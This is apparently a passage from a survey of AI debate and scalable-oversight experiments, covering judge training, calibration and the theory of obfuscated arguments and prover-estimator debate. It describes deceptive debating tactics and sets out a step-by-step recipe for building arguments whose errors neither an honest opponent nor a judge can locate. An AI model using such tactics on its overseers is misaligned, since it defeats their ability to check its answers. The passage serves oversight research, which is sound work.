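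### A yardstick for protocols other than debate

Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that such comparisons don't generalize to other protocols, because judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure.

In a protocol called OpenTrust, the model chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always accepts it. Current models are mostly truthful. On a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer over 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore be more accurate than any protocol with a weak judge, although it involves no oversight.

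As a baseline, consultancy has the opposite problem of being too easy to beat. The judge hears only one side, which is wrong half the time, so debate can do better simply by presenting both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) supports this objection. It included a "double consultancy", in which the judge hears a consultant for each answer but the consultants don't respond to each other. On easy questions, judges were right 73.5% of the time after ordinary consultancy, 82.2% after double consultancy and 82.5% after debate. On hard questions the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Hearing both sides therefore accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage on the easy questions and more than half of it on the hard ones.

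Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure how much better a model does by telling the truth. They call this the agent score difference:

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives to the right answer after a model has argued for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer after a model has argued for that. The two needn't add up to one, because they come from different conversations. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust the judge fully believes the model whichever answer it argues for, so the difference is zero, as it should be for a protocol without oversight.

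In a debate where two copies of a model speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy is being scored, so the new measure amounts to judge accuracy. The objection therefore applies to the comparisons built on the earlier debate results, not to the results themselves. Researchers may be able to correct some of those comparisons without new trials if they kept a record of each judge's final probability and which answer the consultant defended.

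Sudhir and colleagues also released SOlib, a software package that lets a researcher write a new protocol and run it through the same tests as other protocols. In a demonstration, they gave a calculator to the stronger models but not to the judge. Debate performed best, and consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone. The researchers suspected that talking to a consultant made this judge easier to manipulate. The ranking is tentative because the demonstration used only 100 questions and one judge model, GPT-4o mini. Like the earlier experiments, the demonstration also relies on models lying when told to.

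### Weeks with people, hours with models

Human trials are slow. Michael and colleagues took nearly a year to get from the first pilots to final results, and collected 413 debates and consultancies. Khan and colleagues paid for over a thousand hours of judging. Only 953 of their 6,476 human judgments, about 15%, came from the test phase, and most of the effort went into getting the experiment to work.

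That effort isn't necessarily wasted, since according to the practice argument, getting such an experiment to work is much of what researchers need to learn. But it limits how many protocols they can try. Even a simple task takes a participant tens of minutes per question, a team may revise its instructions many times, and each large round with human participants usually takes several weeks to set up.

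Researchers can run these experiments faster by replacing the human with a weaker model. They might have a small model judge debates between two larger ones, or have a model that can read only short texts question one that has read a whole book. A trial then takes hours, and only the protocols that look promising need testing with people. But researchers get no practice working with human judges and learn nothing about misunderstandings that arise only between people and models.

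Two models from the same developer may have no meaningful conflict of interest. If the larger one is simply more capable, the smaller one should just use its answer, as in OpenTrust. To make oversight necessary, researchers have to add the conflict themselves, and the easiest way is to tell a model to defend a wrong answer. This favours debate and consultancy over protocols that have no adversary. These two protocols may therefore be popular because they are easy to automate as well as promising.

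They also suit multiple-choice questions better than open-ended work. In Cotra's original example, someone has to convey what good advice looks like, whereas a debate judge only picks between two given answers. Replacing people with models makes this difference easier to overlook, because fast, automatically scored experiments more or less require multiple-choice questions.

Model judges also behave differently from human ones. Khan and colleagues found that people judging debates were underconfident, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident. Letting judges ask questions left human accuracy unchanged but lowered model accuracy. A protocol tuned on model judges may therefore be unsuitable for human judges.

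### What later researchers kept

QuALITY has been in use the longest. Parrish and colleagues used a draft of it, and Bowman, Michael and Khan, each with colleagues, used it later. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also takes its questions from QuALITY, hides the text from the judge and defines the win rate with essentially the same formula as Khan and colleagues. But it tests whether training models to persuade makes them generalize better, and its judge is a model. For that purpose QuALITY is a convenient game with known answers, so its reuse there provides little evidence about whether the dataset resembles the problem of supervising a system that reasons better than its supervisor.

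The comparison between debate and consultancy has been reused more widely. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) applied it to claims about COVID-19, with 448 sessions of each kind and human judges who often already had opinions. Michael and colleagues had noted that their experiment didn't test the effect of strong prior views, because their judges knew nothing about the stories. The COVID-19 judges recorded their views beforehand and afterwards, which avoids part of the baseline problem. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy, so debate improved on both the judges' initial accuracy and the result with consultancy.

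In 2026 two teams ran the same comparison without hidden text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* creates the gap by using a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the debater and consultant, with human non-experts and mostly weaker models as judges. This gap is closer to the kind that worries critics, since the stronger side may also reason and persuade better. But it is harder to measure, and its size varies from judge to judge.

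Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and visual logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. They also changed the consultancy baseline so that the consultant proposes and defends its own answer, because forcing a model to defend an answer other than its own makes consultancy artificially weak. The debate version adds a critic that can agree or disagree. The judge decides whether the proposed answer is right.

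The researchers tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models. Debate improved the judge's verdicts for three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers, and had no effect for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge, but the results suggest a quick check to run before relying on debate, and a shorter protocol with one answer, one critique and one verdict.

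This design differs greatly from the 2023 protocol. The two sides still write their opening speeches simultaneously, but there is no hidden story and the judge no longer asks questions. The design keeps the comparison with a single adviser, which is used to find out exactly what a second one adds. Earlier experiments made that question precise enough for researchers to answer in later ones, which is better evidence of their usefulness than more results on QuALITY would be.

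Teams have also released data and code, and reuse of the data is easier to document. Parrish and colleagues published 2,944 arguments about 112 passages and built on them in a follow-up. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge on 569 samples from the human debates that Michael's team had published. Training it to predict the right answer made it about as accurate as Claude 2.1 without such training, but training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning made it worse. They also put human debates into GPT-4-Turbo's prompt as examples, and two to four of them raised its accuracy by about six points.

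Debates that people wrote for one experiment thus became training material for another, although the second team used a different protocol. It is harder to tell how much anyone has reused the software. Michael's team released its debating platform and Khan's team released its code, but a later group can copy a design from a paper and write its own program. Sudhir and colleagues built a new package because they wanted one that could handle any protocol.

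## Choosing, training and checking the judges

A research team can download another team's debates, but it has to find and prepare its own judges. Cotra expected the details of this work to matter a great deal, and in some respects the experiments support this. Judges vary widely, one team found a way to pick good ones without an answer key, and a few common mistakes are easy to fix. The evidence that training improves judges is much weaker.

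### What the participants of 2022 worked out

Bowman and colleagues let participants question the assistant however they liked, without giving them a method for getting reliable answers. The participants kept shared notes on what worked.

On the exam questions in MMLU, the judges learned to trust the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions and individual facts before asking for help with the whole question, so that a false answer wouldn't sway them early. Earlier research on human-AI teams had similarly found that people do worse when a system gives its answer before they have tried the problem themselves.

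Participants also put each of the four options to the assistant as a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation after each one. This helped them spot contradictions. Restarting probably also helped because the assistant could be too deferential, accepting participants' misunderstandings as readily as their corrections. Conversations about MMLU averaged 10.9 turns and two restarts. The method didn't always work, since the participant who got the 1939 leadership question wrong had tested two of the options this way.

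People worked differently on QuALITY because they had the story in front of them but no time to read it. They asked the assistant for a quotation that contained the answer, then searched the story for it. When the assistant only paraphrased, they searched for an unusual word it had used. Once they had confirmed a fact, they built it into the next question, for example by asking why a character had missed a party instead of whether he was there. They found the assistant less reliable on questions of interpretation, such as the story's message.

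Having something to check against seems to have affected confidence too. Bowman and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident people were and how often they were right. With the assistant's help, it rose from 6 points to 12 on MMLU but fell from 17 to 7 on QuALITY.

Participants improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, and only five of the eight improved at all. This comparison is too noisy to show much, because eight people answering 50 questions per half gives only 400 answers per half, and chance alone could shift the difference by about six points either way. It would also understate learning by anyone who found a good strategy within the first ten questions, since they would have used it for most of the first half. The result makes a large, gradual improvement unlikely, but participants may still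 have learned something useful early on.

### Where judges of debates went wrong

Michael and colleagues read every human debate that a judge got wrong and recorded the causes, often more than one per debate. Khan and colleagues later did the same for debates between models. The reported percentages are consistent with a total of 24 misjudged debates in the first study and 57 in the second.

| Cause, as a share of wrongly judged debates | Human debaters, 2023 | Model debaters, 2024 |
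|---|---|---|
| Judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | Not possible |
| Honest debater used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| Honest debater didn't answer the opponent properly | 21% | 26% |

Different people assigned these causes using slightly different definitions, and each 2023 figure comes from a handful of debates, so only large differences between the columns mean much.

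Stopping too early is the easiest of these mistakes to fix. In six of the 24 debates, the judge decided after the opening statements, before either debater could answer the other. In two more, the judge switched sides and stopped immediately, so neither debater could respond to the judge's new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggested requiring at least one more round in both situations, or giving judges a stronger incentive to be right. Their judges earned the same hourly wage whatever they scored, and competed only for a place on a leaderboard. If an extra round had corrected all eight verdicts, accuracy would have risen from 84% to almost 90%.

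Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three, so their judges could not choose how many to have. Of the 21 judges, 16 answered a survey, and none of them said they usually decided after the first round.

An extra round helps less when a judge overlooks a clear argument, which was the most common judge error in both experiments. False intuitions are also harder to deal with, but they caused far fewer mistakes in the later experiment. This may be because GPT-4-Turbo was worse than university debaters at exploiting them, or because the team had selected its judges more carefully.

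*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) hints that training judges to check an argument's logic might do more good than warning them about bias. People judged debates in which one debater's case included a bias, such as verbosity. Judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies sided with that debater in 2 of 8 cases, while all the others did so in 119 of 188. Judges who alluded to a bias in their explanations still sided with the biased debater in 8 of 13 cases, about the same rate as judges who noticed nothing. But nobody assigned judges to look for inconsistencies, so those who did may have been better judges already, and two different verdicts among the eight would have removed most of the difference.

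Michael and colleagues didn't tell judges to punish lying, but judges generally decided firmly against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie. The original 2018 debate proposal required this, on the theory that an ideal debater defending the truth would never need to lie. In practice, some debaters defending the correct answer misread the story, and at least one lied on purpose because it seemed the best way to win. The team therefore asked judges only to work out which answer was correct, and let them decide how much a lie should count.

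Asking good questions turned out to matter less in debates than it seemed to in the 2022 trial. As the previous section noted, the judges in Khan and colleagues' study did no better when they could question the debaters, probably because the opposing debater already does much of the questioning. In the 2022 trial, only the judge was there to challenge the assistant.

The same experiment also found no significant difference in consultancy, where there is no opponent. But GPT-4-Turbo had asked questions in place of the judge in the consultancy transcripts, so the comparison shows that people questioned a consultant about as well as a model did, not whether questioning helps.

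### Picking judges without an answer key

Judges in the 2023 experiment differed considerably in accuracy. The best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of that is luck, because Michael and colleagues could identify the best two only after seeing the results. If those two split the 36 debates evenly, a judge of average accuracy would have about a 4% chance of matching either one's record. The judges were also the experiment's debaters, so a good record might come from practice at debating.

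How much the choice of judge matters depends on the protocol. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy varied less from judge to judge in debate than in consultancy. It varied most when a consultant argued for the wrong answer. A team unsure of its judges therefore has another reason to prefer debate.

The obvious way to choose judges is to test them on questions with known answers. Khan and colleagues avoided this for the hard questions, because a real supervisor wouldn't have the answers. They recruited 30 fluent English speakers with good general reasoning skills through Pareto, a platform for hiring annotators, and paid them $35 an hour. Preparing them took several steps:

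1. For a week, the recruits judged 24 easy questions about magazine articles and saw the right answer after each one.
2. For another week, they judged 24 hard questions about science-fiction stories without seeing any answers.
3. The team dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges, and everyone whose written explanations were poor. This left 21 people.
4. Those 21 practised giving well-calibrated confidence levels.
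5. The team spent five weeks trying out versions of the experiment on seven batches of questions.
6. In the test phase, each judge answered 47 new questions over four weeks, again without feedback.

The two criteria in step 3 selected mostly the same people. When the team then looked at the answers, ranking judges by accuracy gave much the same order as ranking them by agreement.

Agreement among judges can substitute for accuracy when most judges are usually right and make different mistakes. Suppose seven judges are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another. Their majority is right about 71% of the time, so a judge who often disagrees with it is probably a poor one. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 29% of the time, and removing judges who often disagree with it removes the best ones.

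That second case can happen. Participants in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* answered questions about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, and those who later read a debate about the question had been right only 41.3% of the time before reading it. Selecting judges by agreement is safe only if the debate has already led most of them to the right answer, which is what a supervisor without an answer key needs to find out. Khan and colleagues could confirm that their method had worked because they had the answers, but someone who uses it on a new task without them has to assume that it works.

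The team added Step 4 because an earlier idea failed. During the first week, the judges saw a score based on the squared error of their confidence levels. Like the logarithmic score of 2023, it rewards honesty in theory, but the judges found it confusing, and many concluded that the best strategy was to be as confident as possible every time. The team removed the score and had everyone spend an hour or two on a calibration game from Metaculus, a forecasting website. This is a good example of the know-how that Cotra had in mind, because the mathematics of the scoring rule can't be used to predict that people will misread it.

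### When to believe a confident judge

If judges are well calibrated, a supervisor can accept their confident verdicts and send the rest elsewhere. Khan and colleagues tested this with judges who read finished debate transcripts. When they dropped every verdict with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of those, compared with 88% overall. The dropped verdicts were therefore still right about 77% of the time. Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does and whether anyone else can handle the dropped questions.

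The same threshold gave a much weaker guarantee in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Accuracy was 61.3% across all the pooled debate judgments, and keeping only those with at least 75% confidence raised it to 74.0%. Raising the threshold to 85% brought accuracy to only 75.0% and left 27.6% of the judgments. The participants were recruited through Prolific and each judged a single debate, so they had no chance to learn from experience. But we can't credit the whole difference to the calibration game, because the questions were also different, the judges couldn't rely on verified quotations from a hidden story, and about half of them started with a false belief about the topic.

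Even experienced judges can be overconfident when they feel most certain. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. The judges saw the right answer after every debate and had a chart showing how their score would change with their confidence, so feedback alone didn't eliminate the overconfidence, though the researchers thought more training might.

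Judges' confidence is also a less reliable sign of accuracy after some protocols than after others. In the COVID-19 experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after a session became 20.0% more confident with consultancy and 9.9% more confident with debate. A filter based on confidence would therefore let through more of these mistakes after consultancy than after debate.

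Combining several judges can help more than filtering. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six verdicts on the same question and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. But each judge had read a separately generated debate, so the improvement may come from averaging out weak debates as much as careless judging. If so, pooling verdicts from six people who read the same debate would improve accuracy less.

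In the 2026 experiment, discussion did not improve on voting. Weighted voting produced the best human result, 65.3%, while groups of two to four people who talked for up to ten minutes after reading a debate went from 63.0% to 62.2%. This result is useful, even though it comes from small groups, because collecting separate verdicts is easier than arranging a meeting. But agreement among judges is weaker evidence when they have all relied on the same adviser. In the 2022 trial, the weighted vote was more accurate than individuals on both tasks, but its calibration error was higher, at 18 points on MMLU and 11 on QuALITY.

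### Checking model judges

Researchers can correct some faults in model judges mechanically. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, model judges sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. GPT-3.5-Turbo did this most, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict while remaining more than 98% confident. The team therefore ran every judgment twice, once in each order. The team also confirmed the judges' preference for length in a tournament between debaters told to write 100, 200 or 300 words, and dealt with it through the word limits mentioned earlier. Overconfidence had no simple remedy, and the judges sometimes trusted quotations that software had marked as unverified.

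Taking the majority of three GPT-4-Turbo verdicts, sampled with some randomness, raised accuracy in debate by about four points, and adding more votes didn't raise it further. In consultancy, voting slightly reduced accuracy, presumably because verdicts based on the same one-sided case tend to repeat the same mistake.

A jury of different models isn't always much better than a single judge. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models on judging whether answers were right or wrong. The best of ten three-judge juries scored 89.61%, while the best single judge scored 89.55% at a third of the cost. The strongest judges shared most of their mistakes. When judges debated one another, the group did worse than its best member alone.

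Variety among the judges did help in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which gave some model judges true beliefs about a topic and others false ones. After deliberating, panels of seven judges with varied personas, drawn at random from five models, improved in accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change small enough to be due to chance. In panels of three copies, a judge who started with true beliefs and ended up in the minority gave in to the majority more often than one who started with false beliefs. Forcing such a panel to reach consensus lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The planted beliefs explain why these scores are so low, but the pressure to conform would be a problem in any panel of near-identical judges.

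A model's own accuracy doesn't show whether it will judge debates well either. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both started at about 85% accuracy in the same experiment. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 rose to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79.0%, though the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. Anyone choosing a model judge should therefore test it on debates instead of relying on general benchmark scores.

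The best length for a debate may also depend on the judge, but the evidence conflicts. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo became markedly less accurate as a judge after two rounds. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained debaters on a model judge's verdicts, found that a weak judge benefited from a longer debate, in which the first debater could reply to the second. The researchers had weakened this judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Preliminary experiments with the normal judge found no benefit. The two studies' results may differ because the debaters were improving during the second study but not the first.

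As the previous section described, GPT-3.5-Turbo became a better judge after training on the correct answers to human debates, but a worse one after training to imitate the judges' written reasoning. Khan and colleagues suspected that imitating people kept the model from learning to deliberate in a way that suited it. Alternatively, the explanations may have left out much of what persuaded the judges. Either way, a good human judge's written reasoning may not be good training data for a model.

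### Learning the skill or learning the test

All three main experiments showed human judges some correct answers. Judges who get this feedback may learn which answers the question writers tend to favour, or how one particular model goes wrong. Neither would help them supervise a new system on questions with no known answers.

Some of what the judges learned seems specific to the experiments. A rule such as distrusting the assistant's arithmetic is about one model from 2022. In the 2023 experiment, judges had to predict which answer the question writer had marked as correct, and some questions were ambiguous or wrong. Michael and colleagues considered it essential for judges to understand how people had written the questions and what mistakes they might have made. They gave immediate feedback to help judges adapt quickly, so that a limited number of debates would show how well the protocol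 worked when everyone performed near their best. That is a sensible way to study debate, but the resulting scores are a poor guide to how the judges would do without feedback.

Khan and colleagues provide the best reply, because they designed their training with this problem in mind. Their judges saw correct answers only for easy questions about magazine articles. They then judged hard questions about fiction for weeks without feedback and were still right 88% of the time in debates. They can't have learned the answers to the hard questions, or the patterns in them, from an answer key. Bowman's team had similarly suggested in 2022 that participants in later trials practise on a different task from the one they are tested on.

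The reply is only partly convincing. The easy and hard questions came from the same dataset and had the same two-answer format and kind of verified quotations. Judges who learned to rely on those quotations, as 81% of the survey's respondents said they mostly did, could keep doing so on the hard questions. That habit might not help in a dispute about a mathematical proof. The team also did not compare its judges with an untrained group, so the 88% shows that judges could do without feedback on the hard questions, but not that their week of training had helped. Judges who read finished debate transcripts without feedback were right between 86% and 92% of the time in the main test and the smaller experiments before it, although the questions and debaters kept changing.

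Some of the lessons also don't depend on what any judge has learned. A team can require extra rounds, take separate votes and swap the order of the answers even if its judges, whether people or models, have never seen an answer key. The objection has little force against these rules, though a team still needs some known answers to find out whether a rule works.

The objection is stronger against model judges. A model trained to predict correct answers may start drawing on what it already knows instead of weighing the arguments, and would then fail on questions it knows nothing about. Michael and colleagues raised this possibility and suggested training models to predict human verdicts instead, though they weren't sure that would be enough. The poor result from imitating written reasoning doesn't show whether this would work, because a model can learn to predict a person's verdict without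 copying the explanation.

A direct test would train one group of judges on one kind of task, leave a comparable group untrained, and give both groups the same debates on a very different task. If the trained group did better, it would have learned something about judging in general. This test would cost more to run with people than another comparison of protocols, but the practice argument depends on the result because it assumes that skill gained on current questions will still be useful on future ones.

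## Arguments too large to check: a flaw found with human debaters

Even a well-trained judge depends on the honest debater to show where the other side went wrong. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that honest debaters sometimes couldn't do this, even when they were sure the other side's answer was false. This is probably the clearest case in which a flaw found in experiments with people changed the theory of debate.

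### Physics puzzles and changing rules

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Beth Barnes, Christiano and Irving had people debate puzzles from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky questions. In one puzzle, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts, and the reader must say what happens to the water level. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.) One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The debaters stood in for a highly capable model. The judge, who found the physics confusing, had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

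The team also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read, a design Michael's and Khan's teams later used. It chose physics partly because the judges then had to handle unfamiliar concepts as well as missing facts.

At first the researchers planned to measure whether debate made judges more accurate than a single explanation did. But the debates kept going wrong, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team therefore set a much higher standard, under which judges should be right more than 90% of the time and lying should feel like a clear disadvantage. When a dishonest tactic worked, they changed the rules and tried again.

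| What the dishonest debater did | How the team changed the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Debaters state separate claims and object to each other's, and the next round deals with one disputed claim |
| Made true statements that together gave a false impression | Debaters can argue about which answer the claims in a round support |
| Used a word in two senses | Debaters can cross-examine each other |
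| Returned to the same question so that the debate never ended | Choosing the next topic costs a debater part of their score |
| Exaggerated probabilities | Scores reward accurate probabilities instead of wins |

The last change was necessary because debaters who are rewarded only for winning usually benefit from exaggerating. If something is 98% likely, a debater who calls it 99.99% likely will look better than an honest one 98% of the time.

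Vague wording became a bigger problem once each round dealt with a single short claim, because a short claim leaves out context. Suppose the dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). They might claim that three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. Each claim is true only if it includes 5, so together they count 5 twice. Whichever claim the honest debater challenges, the dishonest debater can choose the meaning of "between" that makes it true.

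Cross-examination lets the honest debater question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy doesn't know which claim the honest debater will attack, so it has to commit to a meaning. If 5 belongs to only one of the two ranges, the other claim is false, and if it belongs to both, the total is wrong. Researchers can't save a copy of a person as they can of a model, so when a cross-examination answer surprised a human opponent, the two debaters could instead go back to the original statement and replay the debate from there.

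The judges the team recruited through Positly, an online platform, were often careless. The team began accepting only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges could think clearly but still needed the debaters' help.

### How to hide an error from both debaters

None of these rules helped when the honest debater couldn't find the flaw in a dishonest argument. In one debate about water squirting from pipes, Barnes played both sides, so the honest side had all the information the dishonest side had. Her dishonest side used an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. Her honest side was fairly sure that the argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

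Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, published in December 2020, turned this into a general recipe and named the result an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater can build one as follows:

1. Start with the false answer.
2. Pick a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer.
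4. If the opponent challenges either part, defend that part in the same way.

This works because the dishonest debater makes two claims, and the honest debater knows that exactly one is wrong but can only guess which. Let F be the false answer and A a statement that is equally likely to be true or false as far as anyone in the debate can tell. The dishonest debater claims "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". If A is false, the first claim is false, and if A is true, the second is false because F is false.

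Splitting both claims again gives four, each with a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false. But a debate follows only one branch, so the dishonest debater has to invent just ten splits. An honest debater who could always tell which half was false would reach the error in ten rounds, but one who has to guess each time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

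The judge is in an equally weak position. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one error that nobody can locate. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding it. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be flawless or to contain one error, finding a sound step should lower the probability of an error only from 50% to 49.7%. After checking 50 different steps and finding nothing wrong, the judge should still put the probability at 33%.

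Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048, a published number so large that nobody has factored it, to illustrate the problem. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater could still claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number.

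The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about an honest argument. The proof that the quick test works has several steps, and the dishonest debater can claim that one of them must be wrong without saying which. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Honest arguments were long too, with about 30 claims in a diagram that was less than half complete. The sides sometimes disagreed only about whether a claim was 96% or almost 100% likely, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

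One reader asked why the honest debater couldn't start a debate about whether the argument was suspicious. This is difficult because an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and the expert may be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check. Another suggestion was to make both debaters write out their whole argument in advance, which works only for arguments short enough to write out.

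If judges accept a long argument unless someone finds an error in it, dishonest debaters can win. But if judges reject any long argument that might hide an error, honest debaters lose whenever the truth takes a long argument to establish.

### What the experiments added to the theory

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) formalized the idea that lies are easier to refute than to tell. They showed that if both debaters play perfectly, an efficient judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Adding cross-examination extended the result to a larger class. But both proofs assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find an error if there is one.

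Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but an obfuscated argument makes it easier. With 20 splits, the liar has to invent 20 pairs of claims, while the honest debater may have to search through more than a million claims. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters have the computing power to verify. They thought that many important decisions couldn't be justified with arguments small enough to verify.

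Theory had largely identified this problem before the experiments. Barnes and Christiano wrote that Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier, and anyone who knows some cryptography could construct the RSA example without running a debate. Barnes and Christiano considered it new that people debating in ordinary language could often create such situations, and that the results looked much like honest play. Theory couldn't show that the problem would arise in actual debates, such as those about ice cubes.

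The team had to block easier tactics before this one stood out, because a liar in a free-form debate can be vague or change the subject and has less need of an elaborate argument. Researchers who had run only a few free-form debates might have blamed evasive debaters and looked no further, so the finding supports the practice argument as well as the detection argument.

The experiments gave strong reason to take the problem seriously, but the evidence is thinner than its influence suggests. Barnes and Christiano published examples and a recipe, but no figure for how often obfuscated arguments beat honest ones. They said they could construct one for every physics question they had been studying. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors was told that nobody had tested this systematically, so an error that one debater can't find in an afternoon may be obvious to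 a better physicist.

### Prover-estimator debate

A first theoretical repair was to give up splitting. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a version that an honest debater with realistic computing power can win. However, the debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form that people could check. For software, this would mean documenting why every part works.

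Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, brought splitting back but changed what the opponent has to do. The opponent no longer has to find the error, only to give reasonable odds on where it might be:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator says how likely it is to be right.
2. The prover splits the claim into sub-claims, and the estimator gives probabilities for these, including how they depend on one another.
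3. The prover picks a sub-claim to examine next.
4. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right, then splits it in turn.
5. The process repeats until the remaining claim is small enough for a person to judge.

In each round before the last, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the sub-claims. In the last round, it compares the estimator's final probability with the human verdict. The prover gains if it correctly predicted the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it was wrong. Rewards are larger in later rounds.

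In the earlier 100-step argument, the estimator says that the conclusion is false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each step is 99% likely to be right. The prover picks a step and says that 99% is too low. The prover gains 0.01 if the step is right and loses 0.99 if it is wrong. Since the step is right 99 times out of 100, the prover gains nothing on average by lying, even though the estimator hasn't found the error.

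But suppose that all 100 steps are right and the prover knows it. A dishonest estimator can give exactly the same probabilities. The prover now gains 0.01 points whichever step it picks, so the truth scores better than the lie, but the difference is so small that it would take many training debates to learn from it.

The protocol therefore needs a stability assumption. An argument is stable if small doubts about its sub-claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, if each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. For a chain of 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, in a case where two thirds of them do. Overturning that majority requires discrediting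 a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is only 4.

The main theorem has two parts. If the prover can answer every sub-claim correctly and its argument is stable, it can earn an average of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

whatever the estimator does, where d is the number of levels of splitting. And for every prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to at most

(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

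where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computing power. With ρ = 4 and two levels, an honest prover earns at least 1/64. A prover that is right only half of the time earns at most 1/128 plus the margin. If training finds the best strategies, the prover should therefore learn to tell the truth.

The protocol is less useful when the only arguments for a true answer are fragile, because it rejects them. It doesn't accept more lies, though, because the limit on dishonest provers doesn't depend on stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that fuzzy empirical questions may often have stable arguments, while software could check mathematical proofs, which a single wrong step invalidates.

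Several theoretical problems remain. The proof's upper limit on the compute the estimator needs grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each split. That factor is 64 for two sub-claims and over a billion for ten, yet stability often comes from combining many pieces of evidence. A trained model might need far less. The proof also constructs the estimator with a procedure that requires knowing the right answers already, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training would find one. The original preprint's main theorem also contained an error in how it defined stability, which three of the authors later found and fixed in a revision dated July 2026.

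Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) published a shorter account online, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Barnes replied in the comments. She admired the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She saw the original difficulty as distinguishing long honest arguments from long dishonest ones. A judge could always be safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, and she didn't think the protocol solved her 2020 examples. The theorem supports her on fragile arguments, which the protocol still rejects, but the protocol does add a way to reward honest provers for finding a sturdier argument when one exists.

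### The UK safety case

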